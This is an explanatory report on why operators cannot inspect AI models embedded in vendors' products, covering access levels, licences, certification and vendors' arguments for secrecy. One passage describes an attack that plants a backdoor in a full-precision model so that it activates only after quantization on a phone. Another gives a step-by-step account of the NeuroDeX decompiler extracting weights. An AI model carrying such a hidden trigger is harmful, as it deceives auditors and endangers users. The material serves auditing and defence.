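# AI models built into vendors' products: why operators cannot inspect them, and what would let them

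## What embedded AI is and how much of it an operator can see

Embedded AI is an AI model built into another product, such as a turbine controller bought by a power company or a word processor bought by an office. The operator is the organisation that runs the product. It did not build the model and usually did not choose it separately, but it acts on the model's outputs and is responsible for the results. The vendor is the company that sells the product, and it may have bought or rented the model from another company.

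Buyers do not always know that they have bought AI. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), a study of how governments buy AI systems, lists as a common loophole purchases that are not labelled as AI but end up including AI components. US federal rules treat embedded AI differently for reporting and purchasing. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to list their uses of AI, whether standalone or embedded in another system. OMB's purchasing rules, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor. An agency may therefore have to report AI in a product that the AI purchasing rules did not cover.

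One example is a monitor on a power station's generator, adapted from a fictional case in guidance on operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, published the guidance with seven partner agencies in December 2025. In the original case, an organisation with high downtime considers an AI system that would use sensor readings and maintenance records to detect potential generator failures 30 days in advance. The organisation wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk it records is that poor predictions will make it replace equipment too early.

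The plant might instead buy a monitoring product from an equipment vendor with the AI already built in. Some OT devices already come with AI built in, according to the agencies, and some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models locally to detect anomalies.

### From the sensor to the screen

The engineer in the control room sees very little of this. In an invented example, a panel might show generator 2 in red, with a failure risk of 82 out of 100 and advice to inspect it within 30 days. These numbers come from a chain of steps, and a fault in any step can make them wrong.

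The chain begins with sensors, and a generator can have hundreds of them. *Feature Learning for Fault Detection in High-Dimensional Condition-Monitoring Signals* (2018) used data from a hydrogen-cooled generator in a working power plant, where 310 sensors took a reading every five minutes for nine months. To prepare the readings for the model, software lines up their timestamps, deals with gaps, and converts degrees, megawatts and millimetres per second to a common scale.

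Next comes the model itself. One design for this job is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. *Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Method for Rotating Machines* (2021) describes one that works on vibration signals. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt signal lies close to the original. If the vendor trained the generator monitor on readings from healthy machines, the network will rebuild healthy readings well and strange ones badly. The size of the mismatch is the reconstruction error. In its simplest form:

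E = average over all sensors of (x − x̂)²

Here x is the sensor measurement and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it. When E keeps rising, the machine has probably begun to deteriorate.

A high E means only that the readings look unusual. To predict that a bearing will fail within the month, the vendor needs a further calculation, and presumably records of earlier failures to fit it to, which would explain why the fictional buyer asks for maintenance history as well as sensor data. ISO 13374-2, the international standard for machine monitoring software, treats detection and prediction as separate tasks. It lists data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and finally the generation of advice (ISO, 2007).

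Then someone at the vendor or the plant has to pick a threshold, such as a score of 70, above which the panel turns red. The last step is the display, which is designed to leave out detail. For instance, *Diagnostic Method for Hydropower Plant Condition-based Maintenance combining Autoencoder with Clustering Algorithms* (2025) aims to condense a plant's mass of sensor data into a few indices of how close the equipment is to a healthy or a faulty state. An engineer could hardly work without such a summary, but it hides how the numbers were calculated.

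An alarm at a hydropower plant shows why the route matters. *Condition monitoring and early diagnostics methodologies for hydropower plants* (2019) reports that in October 2018 a monitoring system flagged the iron temperature of an alternator. The readings were higher than usual and higher than those of similar sensors nearby, but still below the fixed limit at which the plant's older system would have raised a warning. The operators found that the alternator was fine but the sensor was faulty, and they fixed the sensor. Left alone, the false reading could eventually have stopped the unit. The operators could not have known from a bare "82" whether to check the sensor or the alternator.

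The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm. An expert later worked out that an intermittent short circuit had begun in the hydrogen-cooled generator's rotor on day 169 of the records. Nobody detected it at the time. On day 247 it became continuous and the plant shut down. During those 78 days, a screen with no alarms would have looked the same as it would for a healthy machine.

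### Weights and activations

People who want to look inside a model usually ask for its weights and its activations. A neural network consists of many small units that each do a simple sum. One unit in the generator monitor might take in two readings, vibration in millimetres per second and temperature in degrees above normal. It multiplies the vibration by 0.5 and the temperature by 0.2, adds the results and subtracts 3. If the vibration is 4 and the temperature is 10 degrees above normal, the unit produces 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and passes that to the next layer of units.

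The 0.5, the 0.2 and the 3 are weights. Engineers often call the 3 a bias, but training sets it just as it sets the other two. The weights stay the same from one reading to the next, until the vendor retrains or updates the model. The result, 1, is an activation, which depends on the input. If the vibration rises to 6, the activation will be 2. The few numbers in the middle of an autoencoder, from which it rebuilds the signal, are activations too.

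The arithmetic is simple, but a useful network is hard to understand because it has thousands of such units or many more, feeding into one another, and no one chose the weights for a reason. Training set them to values that made the error small.

### Two other products

The generator monitor is a fairly simple case, with one machine and one score. Products vary a good deal in who supplies the model and who bears the consequences.

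Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic record software that includes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the model's second version at four US health systems. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025. Epic is both the vendor and the model supplier, the hospital is the operator, and the patient is the affected person. The alert threshold matters as much here as it does for the generator. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those thresholds, a patient who scored 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

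Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, adds another company to the chain because some of its features run on language models from the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft switched these models on by default for most of its commercial customers in January 2026, but not for those in the EU, the EFTA countries or the UK. Microsoft is the vendor, Anthropic is the model supplier, and the organisation that subscribes to Copilot is the operator. The affected person could be almost anyone, such as a job applicant whose file a manager asks Copilot to summarise.

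In the power station case, the vendor may have trained the network itself or bought it from another company, and the plant, which is the operator, may have no way to tell which. The affected people are the maintenance crew and everyone who loses power if the generator stops.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers who study AI audits classify access by what an outsider, such as an operator, can obtain. Three of their terms come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" for access to the material that surrounds a model's development.

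| Kind of access | What it gives | Example for the generator monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to supply inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Feeding in a recorded week of readings and noting the score |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus the records and settings around the model, without its weights | The log that shows which model version produced the 82 |
| White-box | The model's architecture, weights and activations | The values in the network's middle layer at the moment of the alarm |
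| Outside-the-box | What lies behind the model: training data, source code, test results, development records | The list of generators whose readings the vendor used for training |

Authors disagree about what each level of access includes, most of all about training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as white-box access. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts the source code and the training procedure under white-box access, but typically not the training data. Anyone who reads that a product has passed a "white-box audit" should therefore ask whether the auditor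 saw the training data.

"Grey-box" is used just as inconsistently. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to the logs, prompts and configuration around a model, but not to its weights. They consider this the most common level of access in practice, and typical for a company that deploys somebody else's model.

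The table follows Casper and colleagues on training data, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun on grey-box access, because logs and settings are what a plant or a hospital can most plausibly hold. Keeping training data separate from the weights is also practical, because a vendor could show a customer its test results without handing over the model, or hand over the model without saying where the data came from. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly uses one scale for access to the model and another for information about it. Even basic information can be scarce. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public agencies, cites earlier research in which governments did not know what data their AI systems had been trained on or which inputs the systems used.

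How much someone can learn about an event depends on their position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can go through its logs and prompts and replay the parts of the system it controls. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who has only the assistant's outputs must infer the cause from its behaviour, and will reach a less certain conclusion. After a false alarm on generator 2, the plant's engineers would be in the firm's position if the monitor keeps a usable log, and closer to the regulator's if it does not.

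Operators may have even less than black-box access, which includes the power to choose the inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least that an auditor should have, and points out that querying an AI system repeatedly is straightforward. That is true of a chatbot, but a monitor wired to a running generator receives only the readings the generator produces, and an engineer can't safely overheat a bearing to test how the score changes. Unless the vendor provides a test mode or a spare unit, the engineer can't choose the inputs. The engineer also can't test the network apart from the software that prepares its inputs, because the screen shows only the combined result.

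### Reaching, understanding and changing a model

Complaints about "black boxes" tend to treat three questions as one: whether the operator can access the model, whether anyone with access can understand it, and whether the operator can change or replace it. The answers often differ for the same product.

Epic's two sepsis models show that getting access to a model is different from understanding it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients. It converted a weighted sum of facts about the patient to a score, so a person who had the coefficients could work out with a calculator why a patient scored 40. The second version is an ensemble of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It uses laboratory values, vital signs, medication, nursing assessments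 and other data. Both models are proprietary, so getting access to one is about as hard as getting access to the other, but a clinician who obtained the second would find it far harder to follow.

The generator's autoencoder is even harder to inspect. If the vendor sent the plant all the model's weights, the engineers would have a very long list of numbers, with nothing to show which ones relate to bearing wear. There are tools for explaining such models, but they are mostly meant for the people who develop them. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether these tools would be adequate for operational technology.

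An operator can have some control over a model without having access to it or understanding how it works. A Copilot customer never holds the weights of Anthropic's models and could not read them if it did, but its administrator can turn the models off on a settings page and lose some features. Microsoft provides a separate setting for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint. Hospitals have a different kind of control. All four health systems in the sepsis study had the second version tuned on their own past patients before they switched it on, which changed the model itself. A hospital can also change the alert threshold without knowing anything about the model's decision trees.

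The power station is probably somewhere in between. Its engineers may be able to raise the threshold from 70 to 80, or mute the alarm and go back to fixed temperature limits. Replacing the vendor's network with another company's is much harder when the model, the software that supplies its data and the display come as one product.

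## What keeps operators away from the model

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why machine learning is opaque. The first is secrecy, when a company or government chooses not to reveal how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people can't read code. The third is the scale of the model. One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognise an 8 by its two loops, but the network does not divide the task into steps like that. Even an expert who can see every weight may be unable to say how it tells an 8 from a 3.

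These reasons need different remedies. A vendor can end the secrecy by handing over the model, and an operator can hire a data scientist, but neither step makes a large network simpler.

Some barriers to inspecting embedded AI have little to do with secrecy. For example, when a vendor shrinks a model to fit a cheap chip, the model also becomes harder to interpret.

### Models that run on the device

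If a product runs its model locally, the weights are already on a device the operator owns. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, reports that developers usually package such a model as one file containing the network's structure, weights, operations, input and output formats, and extras such as labels. Common formats have recognisable file endings, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT, so someone who unpacks an app can often find an unprotected model by searching for them. That person then has most of what white-box access provides. Industrial products may use similar files, but vendors can make the model harder to get at in several ways, some of which are side effects of making it run fast.

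Compilation is one obstacle. A vendor can use a deep learning compiler to turn the whole network into machine code for a particular chip, instead of shipping a model file and a program that reads it. In a model file, the unit from the generator monitor that computes 0.5 × vibration + 0.2 × temperature − 3 would belong to a labelled layer, with its weights in a table. The compiler merges consecutive operations, works out in advance anything that does not depend on the input, and rearranges the weights to suit the chip's memory. The labels and the boundaries between layers disappear. The weights remain because the calculation requires them, but they are now unlabelled numbers in an unfamiliar order.

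A decompiler tries to reverse this. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. Ghidra, a general tool for reverse engineering, converts the machine code into something closer to ordinary program code, divided into functions.
2. A large language model reads the code of a function and picks the operation it performs from a list of candidates. Other operations can be identified from the size of their inputs and outputs alone.
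3. The tool works out the settings of each operation. Some are visible in the code. A repeated multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, shows that the network is averaging over squares of 7 by 7 values.
4. The tool runs the program on any input of the right form and watches the memory. If one function reads from the address where another wrote its result, the two are connected. This reveals the wiring of the network and where the weights are, and the tool copies them out.

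Settings that the code does not show directly can often be calculated. For a layer that slides a small window across an image, the sizes obey the formula

output height = ⌊(input height + 2 × padding − window size) / stride⌋ + 1

where the stride is how far the window moves each time, the padding is the width of the blank border around the image, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The tool knows the two heights and the window size, so it tries whole numbers for the stride and the padding until the formula holds. With an input height of 224, a window of 7 and an output height of 112, a stride of 2 and a padding of 3 will do.

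Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. For the 88 programs that kept their weights at full precision, it rebuilt nearly identical models. It made occasional mistakes, such as identifying a window of 13 as 17. After the researchers corrected some of these by hand, the rebuilt models gave the same results as the originals on the test inputs. In a timing test on four of the models, identifying the operations and their settings took about 40 seconds to five minutes.

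Recovery is much less reliable when the vendor has also reduced the precision of the weights (quantization), because the original weights are no longer in the device. If the compiler stores every weight as a whole number of steps of 0.03, the weight 0.5 becomes 17 steps, or 0.51, and 0.2 becomes 7 steps, or 0.21. (Real steps are usually finer.) With a vibration of 4 and a temperature 10 degrees above normal, the unit now produces 2.04 + 2.1 − 3 = 1.14, where the original produced 1. Quantization makes the model take up less memory and run faster, usually with little loss of accuracy.

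NeuroDeX had to estimate them for the eight quantized programs. On average, the rebuilt model's first choice out of 1,000 categories matched the program's 72% of the time. The match was at least 73% when the compiler had used sample data to set the step size separately for different operations, but as low as 26.4% when it had used one step size for the whole network. A network with the same wiring, trained from scratch on the 5,000 images NeuroDeX used, did far worse, matching at most 0.6% of the time. But an engineer who wants to know why generator 2 scored 82 on a particular Tuesday can't rely on a copy that gives a different answer in more than a quarter of cases.

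Quantization also means that the vendor's original model may be the wrong one to inspect. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that hides a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a particular input, in a full-precision model. The backdoor stays dormant and undetectable until the developer quantizes the model for a phone, when the rounding activates it. An auditor who examined only the full-precision model would miss the backdoor in the version that runs on the phone.

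NeuroDeX also works only if its user can copy the complete program off the device, run it and monitor its memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately scrambling the code could defeat it. They tested only vision models and knew of no mature way to compile a language model into a standalone program. A generator's autoencoder is simpler than many of the networks they tested, so a tool of this kind might well recover it. The plant would then have the layers and the weights, but not the training data.

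Encryption and protected hardware are deliberate barriers. An encrypted model file is unreadable in storage, but the device must decrypt it to run it, which leaves a readable copy in memory for a time. Researchers have extracted many AI models from phones this way. A trusted execution environment, which goes further, is a sealed part of the processor that the rest of the device, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read. The developer can run the whole model inside it or only selected layers. Even an operator who owns the hardware may have only black-box access.

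Even an unprotected device usually has no port for reading activations, the intermediate values a model computes. The software that runs the model keeps these values in temporary memory and passes on only the final output. If the compiler has merged several operations into one, the values between them may never reach memory. Li and colleagues captured intermediate values with debugging tools on test machines, but attaching a debugger to a controller that must respond within milliseconds could disturb the process it controls.

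Shipped phone models are also "inference-only", as Huang and colleagues put it. They can calculate an output from an input, but not the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Many attribution methods need gradients. Researchers have built tools that convert such models back into a form that can calculate gradients, but people can use these tools only after extracting the model.

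### Models that run on someone else's servers

When the vendor or a third company hosts the model on its own servers, the operator receives only the outputs and has no copy to decompile. White-box access then depends entirely on the company that runs the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, and they advise buyers to ask where the models run.

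Even black-box access is usually access to the product and not to the model. In a typical office assistant, the software adds hidden instructions to the user's request, along with passages it has retrieved from the organisation's files. It may route the request to one of several models, depending on the task. Filters may block or alter the request or the answer. The result depends on all of these:

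output = F(request, hidden instructions, retrieved text, model version, filters, chance)

The operator knows the request and perhaps the retrieved text. If the assistant refuses to summarise a document, the cause could be the model, the hidden instructions or a filter, and the user cannot tell which from the screen.

Any of these parts can change without notice. The vendor of an installed product has to send an update to the customer, who may be able to delay or test it. The host of an online model can replace it overnight and keep the same name and screen. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI offered dated versions. A customer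 whose product doesn't show the version would notice at most that some answers had got worse.

Silent updates also undermine an operator's own testing. Suppose a hospital spends three months checking a hosted model against its patient records. If the vendor then replaces the model without notice, the hospital won't know that its results are for a model it no longer uses.

They make past outputs hard to investigate too. For example, a manager might ask an assistant in March to summarise a job applicant's file and get a summary that leaves out a professional qualification. When the applicant complains in June, the personnel department submits the same file and request, and this time the qualification appears. The vendor may have installed a better model or rewritten the hidden instructions, the request may have gone to a different model, or the difference may be due to chance. CISA and ASD's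 ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. The June summary therefore can't show why the March one went wrong, and it couldn't have done so even if the qualification had been missing again.

Switching off a model's deliberate randomness helps make its answers repeatable, but may not be enough. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order of addition inside a model. The resulting differences are tiny, but one can occasionally change which word the model chooses, and the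 rest of the answer depends on that word.

To reproduce the March summary reliably, someone would need the old model, the old instructions and filters, the retrieved text, the route the request took, the random choices and the same order of calculation. Even the vendor may not have kept all of these. The output of a local model like the generator's autoencoder is easier to reproduce because it normally involves no chance, so the same readings put through the same version of the software should give the same score. The plant needs a record of the readings and of the software version used, and the vendor needs to have kept that version.

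### Secrecy and licence terms

Many vendors treat their models as trade secrets, for reasons that include competition and security. In law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights, training data, test results and alert rules can all qualify, so trade secrecy can block both white-box and outside-the-box access.

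Trade secret law does not generally forbid a customer to take apart a product it has lawfully bought. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study and disassemble a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to, and vendors create that duty in the licence.

Siemens, for example, sells software to factories and power companies. Under its *Software Cloud Service Supplement* (2024), a customer may not "reverse engineer, disassemble, decompile, or attempt to discover the source code of any Offering" except where the agreement allows it. The customer may not modify the product either. The company's *Terms of Use* contain a similar ban and give the user no right to the source code, apart from open-source parts. Using a tool such as NeuroDeX on this software would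 probably breach these terms.

The ban in the *Terms of Use* does not apply to acts that mandatory law allows. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. The case concerned ordinary software, and it is less clear whether a model's poor predictions would count as such an error.

Licences can also restrict testing and replacement. Some contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. The clauses are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. A plant bound by such a clause could test its generator monitor but could not warn other plants about what it found. Siemens forbids customers to use its cloud products to develop a competing product. A plant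 that recorded the monitor's scores and trained its own model to imitate them might break a rule like this, particularly if it shared the model.

An operator may have to read several documents together to find out which terms apply. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (August 2026) amend the general customer agreement for AI services and override the supplemental terms where the two conflict. The terms can also change while a product is in use. Siemens Digital Industries Software tells customers that they agree to updated terms by continuing to use its products, as far as their own agreements provide for this. Under Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (March 2024), a customer who did not accept the agreement had to stop using the product and return it. A large buyer can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a plant that has already built its maintenance schedule around a product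 has little bargaining power.

### Suppliers who do not know

Even a cooperative vendor can tell operators only what it knows about the model. If it bought the model already trained and built it into a monitor, it may not know which machines supplied the training data or how the model performed in its developer's tests. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, quotes NVIDIA's annual report, in which the chipmaker warned investors that AI software from NVIDIA or its partners relies on training data that may come from third parties, and that the products may contain undetected defects or unintended bias.

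The operator has a contract with the vendor but usually none with the model's developer, who may be two or three companies further back. This limits outside-the-box access most. If a power plant operator asks whether the training data included hydrogen-cooled generators, the vendor may not know.

### Certification

Certification can stop an operator from changing or replacing a model, though not from reading it. A safety certificate covers a product as the certifier examined it. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, anyone who modifies such a system must analyse the effect on safety and then repeat the affected stages of design and testing. A plant that put a different model into a certified shutdown system would have to do this work, usually without the vendor's original evidence.

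Medical devices raise the same problem. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device's software may need new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency can approve some future changes in advance, but the manufacturer proposes the plan for them, so this approval doesn't let a hospital substitute its own model.

The EU's AI Act adds a legal deterrent. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its provider, including the duty to show that the system complies. These rules do not apply yet, and Saeri and colleagues report that the EU has deferred them to December 2027 or later.

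How much certification matters depends on what the product does. A monitor that only advises the maintenance crew may not need a safety certificate, but a model that can shut down a turbine would need one. CISA and ASD's ACSC doubt that AI systems can always meet the safety standards required in industrial settings, so fewer certified products may contain a learned model.

### What large companies say they cannot see

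There is little public evidence of how operators see the problem. Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies in the world by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model sorted the passages into 24 types of risk, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

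Of the 100 largest companies, 19 acknowledged a lack of transparency or interpretability in AI. The researchers estimate the share among the largest 1,000 at 7.3% (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 11.3%). Among the top 100, such acknowledgements were most common in chemicals and pharmaceuticals (5 of 11 companies) and in trade, transport and utilities (3 of 8). In mining, construction and most other manufacturing, only 1 of 25 companies made one. These groups are small, so the differences between them may not mean much.

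The quoted statements describe different problems. Citigroup complains that most developers do not reveal what data they trained their models on, so users must trust the developers' claims "blindly". IBM similarly says that without the training data, it may be impossible to trace an answer to its source. Mastercard warns that nobody can retrace the reasoning of an inscrutable model after a costly mistake. PNC, a US bank, says that the many variables in a machine learning model interact in complex ways, which often makes its results harder to interpret than those of older statistical models. Disclosure would solve Citigroup's problem, which is secrecy in Burrell's terms, but PNC's problem comes from scale and would remain even if the bank had built the model itself.

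The 19% is better read as the share of companies willing to raise the matter in public than as the share that cannot inspect the models they use. Saeri and colleagues counted statements about AI in general and did not separate AI that a company had bought from AI it had built. Some of the statements, including Citigroup's and Mastercard's, come from reports on generative AI and do not describe a particular product the company uses. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk of any kind, but some of them may know that they can't inspect their suppliers' models and see no reason to say so publicly.

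### Who could lift each barrier

The vendor, or the company that supplied its model, could remove most of these barriers. The entries in the last column apply to neural networks unless otherwise noted.

| Barrier | What it blocks | Who could lift it | Would the model still be hard to understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Making sense of any access the operator has | The operator, by training or hiring people | Yes, though simple models would become readable |
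| Compilation and reduced precision | White-box access | The vendor, by supplying a readable copy of the model at the precision it runs at | Yes |
| Encryption and protected hardware | White-box access | The vendor, or whoever holds the keys | Yes |
| No port for activations | The part of white-box access that shows the model at work | The vendor, by building in a way to record them | Yes, because the recorded values have no labels |
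| Hosting on another company's servers | White-box access and much grey-box access | The company that runs the model | Yes |
| Silent updates | Grey-box access, and reproducing past outputs | The vendor or model supplier, by announcing changes and keeping old versions | Yes |
| Hidden prompts, filters and routing | Grey-box access, and testing the model on its own | The vendor | Partly: people can read prompts and many filter rules, but not the model |
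| Trade secrecy | White-box and outside-the-box access | The vendor, or a court or legislature | Yes, but a simple regression such as Epic's first sepsis model would be readable |
| Licence terms | Decompiling, and sometimes publishing tests or building a substitute | The vendor, or a legislature | Yes |
| Suppliers who do not know | Outside-the-box access | The company that trained the model | Yes: training data can suggest where a model will fail, but not how it calculates |
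| Certification | Changing or replacing the model | The certifier or regulator, usually with the vendor's help | Only if the replacement is also hard to understand |

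## The vendors' case for keeping models closed

Vendors rarely have to explain in public why a customer may not inspect a model, because regulators have mostly asked for less, such as a summary of the training data. The vendors' reasons appear in comments on these milder proposals. Several comments come from BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, OpenAI and Siemens Industry Software.

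### The model as the thing being sold

A model can be expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose the vendor of the generator monitor spent ten years collecting readings from machines that later failed. A rival that obtained the weights would get much of the benefit of those records without collecting any. Once the weights were public, trade secret law would give the vendor little protection.

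The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies, supports explaining automated decisions to consumers in plain language. But it has asked California's privacy regulator to exempt proprietary information, including "algorithm specifications". AdvaMed (2026), the medical device makers' association, wants the US government to rely on industry consensus standards for testing AI instead of creating new third-party evaluation schemes. One of its reasons is that standards can guide testing "without unnecessarily exposing proprietary methods".

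BSA applies the argument to regulators too. In July 2026 BSA told the US Senate that regulators should request confidential documents when they suspect a violation, and should not receive them routinely, because wider sharing brings a risk of accidental disclosure. Simple arithmetic supports this when many organisations hold a copy. If n organisations each have the same independent probability p of leaking the model in a given year, then:

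chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model held a readable copy and had a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999⁷³¹, or about 52%. With a single outside inspector who was equally likely to leak it, the chance would be 0.1%. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong argument against giving every customer the weights, but a much weaker one against a confidential inspection. It is weaker still against giving operators a log of which model version scored generator 2, because the log would be of little use to a rival.

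Vendors also resist some small disclosures. In July 2026 BSA asked the US government to drop a purchasing requirement that suppliers disclose certain changes made to their AI systems because of regulation.

Software companies also buy models, and as buyers they see benefits in openness. In March 2024 BSA praised openly available models because they reduce dependence on one vendor and let organisations "understand exactly what is happening in AI models". The second claim is too optimistic about large neural networks, but operators want something close to that understanding of the models in BSA members' products.

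### Attackers and people who game the rules

The security argument is that disclosing a model's details helps people attack it. When NIST, the US standards agency, drafted an outline for publicly documenting datasets and models, BSA objected that specific details about weights or training data could give attackers a "roadmap".

The generator monitor shows why weights are useful to an attacker. In the single unit described earlier, vibration has a weight of 0.5 and temperature a weight of 0.2. An attacker who knows this can see that a false vibration reading will shift the result two and a half times as much as an equally large error in temperature. Without the weights, the attacker would have to guess or run repeated trials, which the operator might notice.

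The argument predates today's AI products. In 2015 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption to let security researchers bypass software locks. BSA (2015) urged caution, warning that researchers who published flaws on their own judgement would help criminals exploit them. The government granted a limited exemption later that year.

BSA's complaint to NIST was mainly about making information public. It wanted the information fitted to each audience, and a power company that has signed a contract is a much narrower audience than the public. BSA's objection would still allow a vendor to tell operators things that it would not put on its website.

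Secrecy may also stop people from gaming a rule. If thieves learned that a bank's fraud model never flags payments under £500, they would split larger payments to stay below that limit. This is a sensible worry when the people a model judges also supply its inputs, as with fraud checks and content filters. It hardly applies to a sepsis score or to the generator monitor, because their inputs are measurements that the patient or machine does not control.

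### Tested behaviour instead of machinery

A vendor can also argue that its test results don't apply to a model that someone else has altered. AdvaMed defends the system under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in advance some of the changes that a manufacturer plans and makes to a medical device. If a hospital adjusted the model's weights itself, it would be treating patients with a version that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA had examined.

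This is a good reason to stop customers from changing a model on their own, but not from reading it, because reading doesn't change the tested version. Vendors also allow changes they have prepared for, as Epic did when hospitals had its second sepsis model tuned on their own patients' data.

Many vendors would say that customers have little use for a model's internals. A hospital wants to know how often a sepsis score is right, which a printout of several hundred decision trees would not show. Vendors have used a similar argument against much simpler disclosures. In 2023 ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, proposed that certified record software should show users basic facts about its predictive tools. The chair of the EHR Association, which represents makers of such software, called the proposal "too broad" in Electronic Health Reporter's *The Undue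 Burden of ONC's HTI-1 on Providers HIT Developers*, partly because hospitals write many of the alerts themselves, without vendor oversight. Epic said the requirements for predictive models would hurt innovation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is opposing new interoperability transparency rules*. AdvaMed says the transparency and documentation requirements in draft FDA guidance on AI devices would create "substantial burden without proportionate clinical benefit".

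These organisations have an interest in lighter rules, but the radiologists' society RSNA (2026), which speaks for people who use the products, agrees that ONC's prescribed formats burden developers without giving users what they need to understand a tool or judge its effectiveness. RSNA did not, however, object to access itself.

ONC now proposes to remove the requirements as part of a plan to drop 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The family doctors' association AAFP (2026) reports that ONC cited the burden on developers and a lack of evidence that the disclosures were useful.

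Operators may also make little use of even good disclosures because they cannot act on them. AHIMA, the association for people who manage health records, supported requiring vendors to provide the information in a standard format. But it warned that small providers might struggle to evaluate the information, and might be unable to refuse or change a model already built into their record system.

### Using what one does not understand

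People rely on many things they do not understand, and few airline passengers could explain a jet engine. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, use the example of vaccines, which people can trust without knowing the biochemistry because they trust public health institutions. They propose a framework called LoBOX that manages opacity in three stages:

1. Designers reduce "accidental" opacity, which has avoidable causes such as confusing screens and poor documentation.
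2. Experts set limits on the opacity that remains because the model is complex. They might use attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and state the conditions under which the model is valid.
3. Where understanding runs out, institutions provide the grounds for trust, through outside audits, appeals and staff who can override the model.

Complaints or failures can send a system back to an earlier stage. LoBOX also fits explanations to people's roles. Developers and auditors get technical detail, while patients or benefit claimants get a plain reason and a way to challenge the decision. In one example, a neural network helps radiologists find lung abnormalities on X-rays. Engineers monitor it for drift, a loss of accuracy as the data change. The hospital restricts its use when no doctor is involved, and patients can consult a human expert. The system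 can be managed this way even though its developers cannot interpret the network.

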